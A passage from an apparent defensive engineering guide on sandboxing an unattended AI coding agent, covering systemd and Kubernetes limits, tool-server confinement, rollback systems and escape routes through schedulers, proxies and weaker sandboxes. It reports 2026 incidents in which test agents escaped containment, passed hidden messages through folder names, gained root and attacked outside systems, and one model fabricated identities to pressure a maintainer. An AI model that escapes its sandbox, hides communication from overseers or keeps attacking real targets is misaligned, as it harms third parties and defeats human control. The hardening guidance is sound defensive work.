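| Google | Rated its flaw 10 out of 10, stopped trusting folders automatically in unattended runs, and made `yolo` mode obey the operator's list of permitted tools |
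| OpenAI | Split its pipeline into isolated jobs and documented `AGENTS.md` as untrusted input |

Google's change may cause some pipelines to fail silently until their owners update the list of permitted tools, according to the advisory. OpenAI's change protects its own repository, but a team that runs two agents in one workspace has to separate them itself. Novee found similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories, according to SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues*.

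Meged argues that patching one route at a time only moves the problem to another route, and that harnesses should check data again wherever a later step uses it. The three rounds with Anthropic support this. But the tests don't measure how often such attacks happen. A pipeline that reads issues from anyone on the internet is also easier to attack than the nightly job, which reads strangers' text mainly through packages.

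### Confining tool servers

If the team adds the tracker server, it should give it its own account, sandbox and network allowlist. The server needs to reach one host and read its own program and settings, but it doesn't need anything in anyone's home directory. With those limits, it couldn't open Maria's key, whatever path the agent sent. The three identity lines from the nightly service file would also work for this server, with a different account name.

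Separation mostly adds administrative work, because every server has an account, a set of rules and a token to maintain. It can also slow the agent down. Rashidi reports that IsolateGPT, a research system that isolates an agent's tools from one another, added less than 30% overhead on most of the queries its developers tested. If that overhead applied to the entire nightly job, a 20-minute run would take less than 26 minutes.

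AgentBound, another system in Rashidi's survey, derives a permission policy for each MCP server from the server's source code. This saves work, but a policy based on what the code does may allow more than the job needs, so the operator should still check the policy against the job.

A sandboxed server can still misuse its token, so its tools need limits as well. The tracker server could offer only two tools, one to search a single project's issues and one to add a comment, with the project fixed in the server's settings. The agent then couldn't use them to read another project's private issues. However, someone would have to change the server whenever the job needed something new, which a general-purpose tool would already allow.

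The operator can also put a program between the agent and the server to check each call against fixed rules. Rashidi describes one such system, the Open Agent Passport, whose developers reported that a strict policy cut attackers' success rate from 74.6% to 0%. That result holds only if the checking program is secure. Fixed rules also can't determine whether a permitted comment contains a secret, so the tracker's comments should be visible only to the team.

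### Treating the workspace as untrusted output

Making configuration files read-only stops the agent from changing existing hooks and editor tasks, but it also means a person has to repair broken build scripts. The protection is incomplete because the agent can still create new files and must be able to edit `package.json`, which can also define commands.

The publishing program avoids this problem because it accepts only version changes in the dependency files. For a JavaScript project, those files are `package.json` and the lock file, which records the exact version and download address of every package. The program should read both as data, without running `npm`, and check that every new download address points to the approved registry. This rule excludes updates that also need code changes, so the agent should describe those in its report for a developer to handle.

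People should also be careful with the files an agent leaves behind. Docker warns that git hooks don't appear in `git diff`, the usual command for reviewing changes, so a reviewer who relies on it can miss a malicious hook. A test report can also be dangerous if it is a web page. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) describes flaws in Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop that let a local web page, opened in the tool's built-in browser, read the rest of the disk. Codex and VS Code still had no fix on 29 October. A developer investigating a failed run should read its logs as plain text, or open the workspace in another disposable VM.

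Opening the pull request can cause code to run before anyone reviews it. Many teams automatically build and test every pull request, and that build would install the new package versions outside the nightly sandbox. An update to a malicious version looks like any other version number change, so the publishing program's checks wouldn't catch it. GitHub normally withholds secrets from builds of pull requests that come from a fork, a separate copy of the repository. But the nightly job pushes its branch to the team's own repository, so the build may have access to the team's secrets.

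The team should therefore run builds of the job's branches in a disposable machine, without deployment keys or write access to the repository, and release secrets only to builds of the main branch. Tests that need a real password then can't run until someone merges the update, so a few faults that earlier tests would have caught will reach the main branch. Alternatively, the team could have a person approve each build first, which would delay the results until morning but let the reviewer look up an unfamiliar package before its code runs.

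## Scheduling, limiting and cleaning up after runs

The nightly job still needs something to start it at 02:00, stop it by 02:45 and clean up what it leaves behind. Limits on files and network connections do none of this. For example, agent-sandbox, an open-source sandbox for AI agents on shared computing clusters, sets no default limit on processor time, memory, processes or disk space, according to its *Security Policy*.

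### The timer and the service file

A systemd timer is a short file that starts the service of the same name:

```
# deps-agent.timer
[Timer]
OnCalendar=*-*-* 02:00:00 UTC

[Install]
WantedBy=timers.target
```

The time zone matters because many countries change their clocks at around 02:00. Without `UTC`, one night a year could have no 02:00 and another could have two. If the server is off at 02:00, systemd skips that night's run, which is fine for dependency updates.

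The limits go in the service file, together with the identity, file and system-call lines from earlier:

```
# deps-agent.service
[Unit]
OnSuccess=deps-publish.service
OnFailure=deps-alert.service

[Service]
Type=oneshot
ExecStart=/srv/deps-agent/run-job
TimeoutStartSec=45min
TimeoutStopSec=30s
MemoryHigh=3500M
MemoryMax=4G
MemorySwapMax=0
TasksMax=512
CPUQuota=200%
```

`Type=oneshot` suits a job that runs once and exits. systemd treats such a service as still starting until its main process finishes, so the operator has to set the time limit with `TimeoutStartSec=`, which is off by default for these services. `RuntimeMaxSec=` has no effect on them, according to systemd's manual. At 02:45 systemd signals the job to stop, and 30 seconds later it kills whatever is still running.

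Clean-up commands belong in `ExecStopPost=`, because systemd skips `ExecStop=` if a service times out before it has finished starting. The workspace has to stay until the publishing program has finished with the changed dependency files.

### How control groups enforce the limits

A control group is a set of processes whose combined resource use the kernel tracks and limits. Systemd creates one for each service. A new process starts in its parent's group, so the harness, the test runner and anything a package's install script launches all share one group. Systemd writes the limits into the group's files, such as `memory.max` and `pids.max`. Root owns these files, so the job can't raise its own limits or move to another group.

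- **Memory:** above 3,500 MB, the kernel slows the group down and tries to reclaim memory. If it can't keep the group under 4 GB, it kills a process inside the group, so the server's other programs are safe. `MemorySwapMax=0` stops the job from using disk space as extra memory, which the 4 GB limit doesn't count.
- **Processes:** once the group has 512 tasks, it can't start another. Each thread counts as a task, so a test suite with many threads may need a higher limit.
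- **Processor time:** 200% means two processors' worth. By default, the kernel measures this over periods of 100 milliseconds, so the group gets 200 milliseconds of processor time in each one.

When the main process exits or runs out of time, systemd by default stops everything left in its control group. A process can detach from its parent and its terminal, which often lets it outlive a cron job, but it stays in the control group.

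These limits don't cover disk space. A VM's virtual disk has a fixed size, which caps how much space a job can use, but a job that runs directly on the server needs a disk quota.

The limits also apply differently to a VM. On the host, the whole VM is one process with a few threads, so `TasksMax=` doesn't limit the processes inside it. The 4 GB has to cover both the guest's memory and the monitor's, so the guest should get less, perhaps 3 GB. If `run-job` starts the VM or container through a background service such as Docker, that service creates the processes, normally outside the job's control group, so the operator has to set the limits in Docker.

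### The $5 limit

The kernel can't count model spending, but every model call passes through `deps-proxy`, so the proxy can enforce the limit. It knows the exact cost of a call only after the reply arrives. Before forwarding a call, it should therefore reserve the most that the call could cost:

reserved = input tokens × input price + maximum output tokens × output price

Suppose the prices are $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A call with 40,000 input tokens and at most 4,000 output tokens reserves $0.12 + $0.06 = $0.18. If the run has already spent $4.90, the proxy refuses the call. If the proxy allows the call, it replaces the reservation with the actual cost when the reply arrives. Without reservations, several simultaneous calls could each pass the check and together exceed the limit.

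### The same job in Kubernetes

Kubernetes runs containers across many machines. Its version of a timer is a CronJob, which starts a Job. The Job runs the container in a unit called a pod.

| Purpose | systemd | Kubernetes |
|---|---|---|
| Start time | `OnCalendar=` | `schedule: "0 2 * * *"`, `timeZone: Etc/UTC` |
| 45 minutes | `TimeoutStartSec=45min` | `activeDeadlineSeconds: 2700` on the Job |
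| Memory | `MemoryMax=4G` | Memory limit of `4Gi` |
| Processor time | `CPUQuota=200%` | CPU limit of `2` |
| Number of processes | `TasksMax=512` | `podPidsLimit` in each machine's settings |
| Disk space | Quota or fixed-size disk | `ephemeral-storage` limit |
| No second attempt | Default | `backoffLimit: 0`, `restartPolicy: Never` |
| No overlapping runs | Default | `concurrencyPolicy: Forbid` |
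| No root | `User=`, `NoNewPrivileges=yes` | `runAsNonRoot: true`, `allowPrivilegeEscalation: false` |

Two Kubernetes defaults are unsuitable for agent runs. Kubernetes retries a failed Job up to six times, running the agent again each time. It also gives each pod a credential for the cluster's control service. If that credential has broad permissions, the agent could use it to start new pods without the limits in the table. Setting `automountServiceAccountToken: false` keeps the credential out of the pod.

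### Failing closed

A job fails closed if it refuses to run when a protection is missing. Claude Code does not fail closed by default. If its sandbox can't start, it shows a warning and continues without it, according to Anthropic's documentation as of June 2026.

The default is defensible when a developer is at their desk, because they can see the warning and install the missing package or watch the session more closely. When the job runs at 02:00, the warning goes into a log. If someone rebuilds the VM image without `socat`, one of the two packages that Claude Code's sandbox needs on Linux, the next run still updates the dependencies and opens a pull request. Nobody has a reason to read the log, so the job could run unsandboxed for months. Permission rules still apply, but they have to allow the test runner, which executes third-party code.

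These settings make Claude Code refuse to start without its sandbox, and stop the agent from retrying a blocked command outside it:

```
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false
  }
}
```

These settings should go in the managed settings file, which an administrator controls, because its values override the same settings in a project's own file. A project's file can still add to `excludedCommands`, the list of commands that run outside the sandbox, so the team should check the repository for such additions.

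An operator may not notice when agent-sandbox falls back to a weaker sandbox. It tries bubblewrap, then Firejail (a similar tool that installs with root privileges), then Landlock. According to *Admin Hardening Options*, it can end up with Landlock alone on Ubuntu 24.04, which restricts the user namespaces that bubblewrap needs, unless an administrator steps in. Landlock still blocks files outside the permitted directories, so a quick test would pass, but the agent can see the host's other processes and connect to its local services. The operator can prevent this fallback by naming the required tool in the configuration.

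Systemd's `IPAddressDeny=` setting has a similar gap. It blocks network addresses, but according to systemd's manual, it has no effect on systems without the necessary kernel support. The nightly job doesn't depend on this setting because it removes the network connection altogether.

Failing closed, or refusing to run when a protection is missing, does very little harm here because a missed night only delays some updates by a day. The choice is harder for an agent that repairs outages, since refusing to run could do more harm than running without one protection.

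### Schedulers as a way out

A process's children inherit its user ID, sandbox and control group. If the process uses a scheduler to start a job, the scheduler creates the new process, which inherits the scheduler's limits instead.

Slurm allocates a computing cluster's machines to jobs. Its `sbatch` command hands a script to a central controller and exits, and the job may start much later, according to Slurm's *sbatch(1)* manual page. Researchers use `sbatch` all the time, so an agent on a cluster would be far less useful without it. But a sandboxed agent that can call `sbatch` directly may be able to run a job with all of its account's access and none of the sandbox's limits.

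agent-sandbox handles this with a proxy it calls the chaperon. The sandbox hides Slurm's commands and authentication service from the agent, which has to send its requests to the chaperon instead. The chaperon checks each request against a list of permitted options and starts the resulting job inside the same kind of sandbox. *Security Policy* rates this protection as "hard" with bubblewrap or Firejail, but as "none" with Landlock, because the agent can still connect to Slurm's authentication service and bypass the chaperon. These are the project's own ratings, and it describes the sandbox as best-effort.

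With Landlock, the agent can also reach systemd's user manager, which starts services for ordinary users without root. *Admin Hardening Options* therefore requires Landlock installations to turn off the user manager. Its analysis covers kernels up to Linux 6.11. Newer versions of Landlock can restrict these connections, but only if the sandbox uses the new rules.

In the nightly job, the service file hides the sockets for D-Bus and the user manager. Some local sockets have no file to hide, and a process that shares the host's network namespace can reach them, so removing the network connection also blocks access to them. The `no_new_privs` flag disables the usual `crontab` and `at` commands, which need extra privileges to save a scheduled job.

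If an agent must submit jobs, a quota limits the damage it can do. One example in *Admin Hardening Options* gives the agent its own Slurm account, with at most 10 running jobs, 64 processors and two graphics processors.

### Tasks that agents schedule for themselves

Some harnesses let an agent schedule its own later work, such as checking a slow build again in an hour. Whether that work runs in a sandbox depends on which program starts it.

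Claude Code can schedule tasks inside a running session. These tasks run in the same harness and sandbox as the session and stop when it ends. Anthropic's hosted tasks run on Anthropic's machines, so the team's service file has no effect on them and only their own settings limit them.

OpenClaw's scheduler is part of its gateway, a long-running program that starts the agents. OpenClaw can sandbox some sessions and leave the user's main session unsandboxed. If a sandboxed agent schedules a task and the gateway starts it in the main session, the task could therefore run without a sandbox. The operator should withhold the scheduling tool from sandboxed sessions, or check what a scheduled task can read before relying on it.

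The nightly job already has a timer, so its agent doesn't need a scheduling tool at all.

### What one run leaves for the next

| What remains | Risk if the next run uses it | What the nightly job does |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace | Altered scripts, git settings or test files | Clones the repository afresh |
| Package cache | Tampered or outdated packages | Starts with an empty cache |
| Harness memory and session history | Planted instructions, or data from other projects | Keeps neither |
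| Credentials | A later run, or a thief, can use them | Revokes them after each step |

The harness's memory is the easiest thing to overlook when cleaning up after a run. *Security Policy* notes that agents need write access to their configuration directories, so an agent working on one project can read session data from another. Injected instructions can also persist there. If Monday's agent reads a malicious release note and saves its advice as a memory, Tuesday's agent may follow that advice without seeing the note. Other files in the workspace can also carry injected instructions into later runs, and some may run later outside the sandbox.

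Permissions can also outlast the step that needed them. Rashidi's survey covers PORTICO, a research system that gives the agent a separate, time-limited permission for each subtask and withdraws it when the subtask ends. The nightly job uses short-lived tokens to do much the same thing with simpler tools.

A fresh environment every night removes all of these leftovers, but the job has to download every package again, which could take several of its 45 minutes. The agent also loses useful facts, such as that a certain update always breaks one test. The team can keep such facts in a file in the repository, where a person reviews each change.

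A read-only package cache, filled by a separate job, would save most of the download time. The project's lock file usually contains checksums that reveal a tampered copy of a package the project already uses. It has no checksum yet for a version the agent is adding that night, so the job that fills the cache should not run any package code. A fresh environment doesn't remove the source of an attack, since a malicious release note will still be there the next night.

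Clean-up at the end of a run isn't reliable on its own. If the system kills the chaperon abruptly, for example, its clean-up code never runs and its temporary files remain. The nightly script should therefore begin by deleting anything left over from the previous night.

### Overlaps, logs and alerts

Systemd won't start a second copy of the service while the first is running. Cron will, so a cron job needs a lock, which the standard `flock` command can provide. Unreviewed pull requests can still accumulate if nobody has reviewed Monday's before the job runs again on Tuesday at 02:00. To prevent this, the publishing program should look for an open pull request from the job and replace it.

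The agent can change the harness's logs because both run under the same account, which needs write access to them. The logs are useful for debugging but poor evidence after an attack. Programs outside the sandbox keep more reliable records. Systemd saves the job's printed output in the system journal, which `deps-agent` can't edit, and `deps-proxy` records every connection the job attempted.

For a job that runs directly on the server, Linux's audit system can also record each file opened and each program started. *Admin Hardening Options* points out that the audit system identifies users by number, so the agent needs a separate account to distinguish its actions from a person's. For a job in a VM, the host's audit log shows only the VM process.

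agent-sandbox keeps the chaperon's logs inside the project directory with bubblewrap and Firejail, which can make them read-only to the agent. Landlock can't, according to *Chaperon Slurm --output / --error Staging*. By default, the chaperon deletes its logs after seven days. That may be too soon for an unattended job, since people sometimes discover a leak weeks later.

If the run fails, the `OnFailure=` line starts a small service that alerts the team. But it can't report a run that never began, for example because someone turned off the timer while fixing the server and forgot to turn it back on. A different machine should raise the alarm if no success message has arrived by, say, 03:15 each night. The publishing program should send that message only after it has opened a pull request or confirmed that there was nothing to update.

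### Undoing changes with YoloFS

The review that Rashidi cites, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), covers 290 misuse reports. Among the incidents and demonstrated attacks where recovery could be judged, 40% involved some permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to undo. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. People post dramatic failures more often than minor ones, so these figures probably overstate how bad a typical accident is.

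Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem that holds back an agent's changes until a person accepts them. The agent can't approve the changes itself. It sees its edits as if they had been applied, but the original files stay untouched. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed, and the agent can return to an earlier snapshot.

YoloFS was tested with Claude Code on 11 small projects in which an ordinary-looking command secretly did damage, such as a code formatter that deleted documentation. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight projects. It accepted the damage in the other three because the changes seemed to fit the task, but a reviewer could still have rejected them. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten projects and asked the user in one. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a harmful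 change was easier to spot than it would be among the thousands of files that a package update can touch.

On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it, and needed user input an average of 0.4 times per task instead of 0.9. YoloFS read and wrote large files within about 2% of the normal speed. If nobody answers a prompt, it refuses access, which is the right behaviour for a background job.

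YoloFS has an advantage over git because git ignores files outside the repository and keeps its history in an ordinary directory that an agent can delete. But YoloFS is a kernel filesystem, so an administrator has to install it. The nightly job gets much of the same benefit from a disposable workspace and a publishing program that accepts only version changes.

### Fast rollback with DeltaBox

YoloFS restores files but not running programs. After a rollback, a program may still hold data from files that no longer exist. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox that restores both together. To save the files, it freezes the current layer of changes and puts an empty one on top. To save a running program, it makes a frozen copy that shares memory with the original until one of them changes it.

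Dong and colleagues measured this on software-repair tasks in which an agent tries many solutions and often returns to an earlier point. The table shows the average time for each operation.

| Sandbox | Save | Restore |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |
| CubeSandbox | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |

DeltaBox also saves while the agent waits for the model, so the 10.83 ms doesn't delay the agent. In full replays, saving and restoring took 41.5% of the running time with E2B and 46.3% with CubeSandbox, but added only 1–2% with DeltaBox.

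The nightly job wouldn't benefit much from DeltaBox unless it saved its state after every command. For 500 commands, that would add about nine minutes with E2B and almost no time with DeltaBox. A single snapshot before the tests takes about a second even with E2B.

DeltaBox is faster partly because it saves less. E2B and CubeSandbox save a whole VM, while DeltaBox saves the agent's processes and the task's repository but not other files in the VM. In Zhong and colleagues' reports, 42% of the harm reached beyond the project.

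### What rollback can't undo

A snapshot contains only the state of the machine it covers. If the agent posts a comment, the hosting service stores a copy on its own servers and may email it to everyone who follows the project. Restoring the sandbox from the snapshot doesn't remove those copies, or the model provider's copy of any secret the agent sent it.

Rollback can even make things worse, because it restores the agent's memory from before the comment. The agent then doesn't know it has already posted and may post again. A repeated payment does harm, unlike a repeated package download.

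Dong and colleagues suggest three ways to handle actions on remote systems: the service can support cancellable transactions, the sandbox can delay messages until the work is final, or the agent can take a second action that compensates for the first. The nightly job uses the second, since the publishing program contacts the hosting service only after the agent has stopped. If the pull request turns out to be wrong, the team can close it, but by then an automated build may already have run the new packages.

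## Cases in which test agents reached real systems

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its own models had entered real organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI's agents had to break through several protections, whereas Anthropic's models used an internet connection that somebody had left open by mistake.

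### How OpenAI's agents got out

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether models can find and exploit flaws in software. It had turned off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the most the models could do. Some of the tasks may have had no solution, and agents that got stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the damage, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

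*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI. They spent six days at OpenAI and didn't assess its security fixes.

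In August, OpenAI published a technical report on the controls and how they failed. The agents had no direct internet connection. They installed packages through JFrog's Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI ran on its own network. Artifactory had internet access so that it could fetch packages from public registries, and it kept copies of them. The agents exploited flaws in Artifactory, some previously unknown, to make it send requests to other addresses.

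Each agent worked in a container meant to isolate it from the machine underneath. On 9 July, two agents separately gained root access on the virtual machines beneath their containers. One of them then tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the attempt even though the container had failed, but the agent then got around them through Artifactory.

Ten days later, agents escaped from one of Artifactory's containers and gained root on the host machine. They used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel, so an up-to-date kernel would probably have stopped them. From there they took over the whole cluster.

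Many workloads shared one Artifactory credential, which OpenAI had provided so that agents could download packages. It also let the agents write files, so they could leave notes for one another without exploiting anything. On 26 June, agents found a flaw that let them use this credential to obtain an administrator's credential.

OpenAI had meant these agents to work separately, but they used Artifactory's storage to leave each other messages. In the first message, on 12 May, an agent asked whether anyone had a missing file. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory and removed the shared credential from new workloads. The agents then put their messages in the names of folders, which they could create without logging in. Wijk and colleagues point out that Artifactory isn't designed to keep its users' activity separate.

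On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material that agents from an earlier run had left in the storage, and used it to become administrators again. The nightly job starts with a fresh workspace, but that wouldn't remove anything left in a service outside the sandbox.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| May | An agent tries to reach the internet through Artifactory on 8 May and fails. Others succeed by 26 May. | A team notices the messages and the internet access, but the leaders of the July response don't know about them |
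| 27 June | A monitoring tool reports scanning inside the research network | On-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the run needn't stop |
| 4 July | Artifactory fails under the agents' heavy use | OpenAI finds signs of a takeover the next day, rebuilds the service and restarts the tests on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | The tests continue |
| 11–13 July | Agents run commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and copy four private code repositories | Hugging Face stops the attack and discloses it on 16 July |
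| 19 July | An alert reports unusual activity involving Artifactory's accounts | OpenAI begins stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

The alert on 27 June was the best opportunity to stop the agents. The responders had already worked out that the agents were using Artifactory to post messages to each other and to reach other systems. If the responders had halted the run until Artifactory was secure, the attack on Hugging Face two weeks later would probably not have happened.

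OpenAI's July repair blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator access and restricted the requests they could make, but Artifactory could still connect to the internet. Agents found another way to reach the internet through it less than two days after the rebuilt service came online.

During the delay on 19 July between the alert and the first attempts to stop the tests, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage for credentials. Some of these belonged to the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

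Hugging Face disclosed the attack three days before OpenAI's security team raised an alert, which concerned OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer to ask whether the breach affected its data. OpenAI's first announcement (2026) nevertheless credited its own security team with discovering the activity.

OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitoring after studying this incident, so the incident isn't a fair test of how well the monitoring would detect a new kind of attack.

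### Which of OpenAI's changes suit a small team

OpenAI was still building some of its new protections when it published the report. The table shows how a small team could apply the main changes to the nightly job.

| OpenAI's change | Suitable for a small team? | Version for the nightly job |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual-machine sandboxes for untrusted code | Yes | The microVM, or a rented server that the team deletes |
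| Two independent layers of network control | Yes, in a simpler form | No ordinary network connection in the VM, plus firewall rules for the proxy |
| Supporting services isolated, restricted or replaced | Yes | Downloads only from the registry, and no shared storage the agent can write to |
| Faster shutdown | Yes, if it is automatic | The proxy ends the run after several refused connections |
| Monitoring of models' reasoning, with staff on call at all hours | Mostly no | Logs outside the VM and an alert in the morning |

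The second network layer matters because the agent can reach `deps-proxy`, which can reach the internet, as with Artifactory. If an agent took over the proxy through a flaw, the allowlist would no longer protect anything, and the agent would also have the model key.

Firewall rules on the host for the `deps-proxy` account can limit the damage, as long as that account can't change them. They should at least block the office network and the cloud metadata address. Allowing the proxy to reach only the registry's addresses would be stricter, but the rules would break whenever those addresses changed.

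If the team fills a read-only package cache before 02:00, it can also remove the agent's route to the public registry. This is safer than a service that fetches whatever the agent requests, but any update that needs a package missing from the cache will fail.

OpenAI expects its staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. A sleeping team can't do that, so the nightly job needs an automatic stop. The job could stop after five refused connections, but some packages try to send usage statistics during installation, so the team should choose the number after a few supervised runs. If a false alarm stops the job, the team misses one night's updates.

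A person also needs a quick way to stop everything:

```
systemctl stop deps-proxy.service
systemctl disable --now deps-agent.timer
systemctl stop deps-agent.service
```

This assumes the proxy runs as a systemd service of that name. The first command stops the proxy, which cuts off the VM's only connection. The second prevents the next night's run, and the third ends the current one. The team should then revoke the job's tokens.

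### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs that found three incidents. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

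All four cases happened in exercises built by Irregular, an outside testing company. In each exercise, the model's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to its prompt, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access.

| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it couldn't abort its task | Anthropic hasn't yet studied this case in depth |
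| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one, in four separate runs | Recognised that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python, and 15 real systems installed it | Maintained that the internet was simulated and continued |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |

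None of these models had to break out of a sandbox. In the first three cases Anthropic disclosed, they got into the outside systems with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. Each run involved a single agent, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide what the agents had done. It believes proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' behaviour, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. In September, it said it shouldn't have made such strong claims based only on what the models had written. It now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and were willing to cause harm to finish a task.

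Part of the evidence comes from rerunning the models from points in the original transcripts with some details changed. Mythos 5 still attacked when Anthropic made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 was much less likely to continue when the transcript contained clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model may have stopped by luck, since it continued in most of its reruns.

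According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks its testing partners to isolate each test, keep keys outside the sandbox, and check the configuration before every evaluation, all of which a small team can also do.

Anthropic also recommends writing limits as instructions, not as facts about the environment. If a connection turns out to exist, "You should not access the internet" still applies, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false and the model may conclude that whatever it can reach is part of the exercise. The nightly prompt should therefore tell the agent which hosts it may contact, and not claim that it can't reach any others.

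### Exceptional ability or ordinary failure

OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack unprecedented and said it involved state-of-the-art hacking ability. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, wrote in a personal post for Planned Obsolescence that it was a major warning shot. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers say better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

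Critics blame OpenAI's engineering. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, argues that basic practices would have prevented the attack. She also argues that talk of autonomous models lets the company avoid responsibility while advertising its products. The writer Cal Newport points out that systems built for ExploitGym are supposed to get around restrictions and break into servers, and attributes the incident to "sloppiness". Jason Keirstead of LangGuard AI told The Stack that the agents' access to a caching proxy was unnecessary.

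There is good evidence that the agents were unusually capable. They found previously unknown flaws in both Artifactory and Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites unnamed sources who claimed that the attack took hours and would have taken a human weeks. OpenAI's timeline supports this only for part of the attack. The agents went from running code on one Hugging Face server to controlling several clusters in under 13 hours, but the whole intrusion lasted about three days and followed several days of preparation.

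The evidence of ordinary failures is just as strong. OpenAI gave many workloads the same credential, left a known kernel flaw unpatched and let a run continue after its staff had found agents misusing Artifactory. These failures could all have been exposed without an advanced model.

In early July, OpenAI fixed one flaw and the agents soon found another, so fixing individual flaws was not enough against agents this capable. But OpenAI's network controls stopped an agent that had become root until it went through Artifactory. Removing Artifactory's internet connection might therefore have prevented the attack, however many flaws the agents could find. Khlaaf is probably right that better engineering would have stopped this attack, but the engineering has to meet a higher standard than it would for weaker agents.

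In Anthropic's cases, misconfiguration gave the models internet access, but it doesn't explain why they kept attacking. In a separate case in July, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model submitted malicious code to a real project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The attack failed. When Anthropic replayed the run from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of attempts, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The choice of model therefore also matters, even when the sandbox is the same.

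Commercial interests affect both sides of the dispute. An expert quoted by Live Science advises separating the technical evidence from the marketing, since AI companies benefit from looking both capable and responsible. Some critics also have products to sell. Writing for the security company Sophos, McKerchar argues in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* that long-established security practices determined the outcome in both companies' cases. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of the software vendor Coder argues that a properly configured sandbox would have changed the outcome. OpenAI's technical report is stronger evidence than any of these opinions, partly because much of it is unflattering to OpenAI.

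### How the tests differed from the nightly job

| | The tests | The nightly job |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Break into software or another machine | Update dependencies and run tests |
| Hacking safeguards | Reduced or turned off | The provider's normal safeguards |
| Length | 10 to 34 hours of active work per run in Anthropic's incidents | 45 minutes |
| Number of agents | Tens of thousands in OpenAI's tests, one per run in Anthropic's incidents | One |

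These differences make a similar attack by the nightly agent much less likely. OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's normal harness and instructions could cut attempts to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. Anthropic also considers this behaviour unlikely when nobody has asked the model to carry out a cyberattack.

The first attempt to get online in May came from an agent training on a spreadsheet task, not a hacking task. The spreadsheet referred to files on Google Drive. When the agent couldn't open the links, it tried to attack Artifactory to get internet access. In another training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular update time, but the website had no setting for this. The agent discovered that its browser had root privileges, used them to give itself root, and changed the time.

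Both cases show that an agent may look for a way around its limits when it can't finish an ordinary task. They don't show how often a released model would do this, because the models were in training and lacked the protections that OpenAI adds to its products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports a similar finding for ExploitGym. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

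The nightly agent will sometimes face an impossible task too, such as an update that needs a file from a blocked server. If the agent stops and reports the problem, the job should treat this as a normal result. Restarting the agent until the tests pass gives it more time to look for a way around the block.

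## Testing whether the sandbox holds

To test the sandbox, the team has to make the nightly job attempt actions the sandbox should block. A pull request each morning doesn't show that the limits work, because the job can succeed without them.

### Preparing a test run

The checks go in a script, `sandbox-check`, which root owns and the job can't edit. An administrator switches the job to test mode, and the usual timer starts the usual service with the same VM image and account. `run-job` runs the script once itself, then starts the harness and gives the agent a prompt whose only instruction is to run the script.

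The service file on the host confines only the program that runs the VM. The guest has its own kernel, so the settings for identity, file access and system calls also have to be in a service file inside the guest. Otherwise the agent runs without those restrictions.

The test needs three things in place beforehand:

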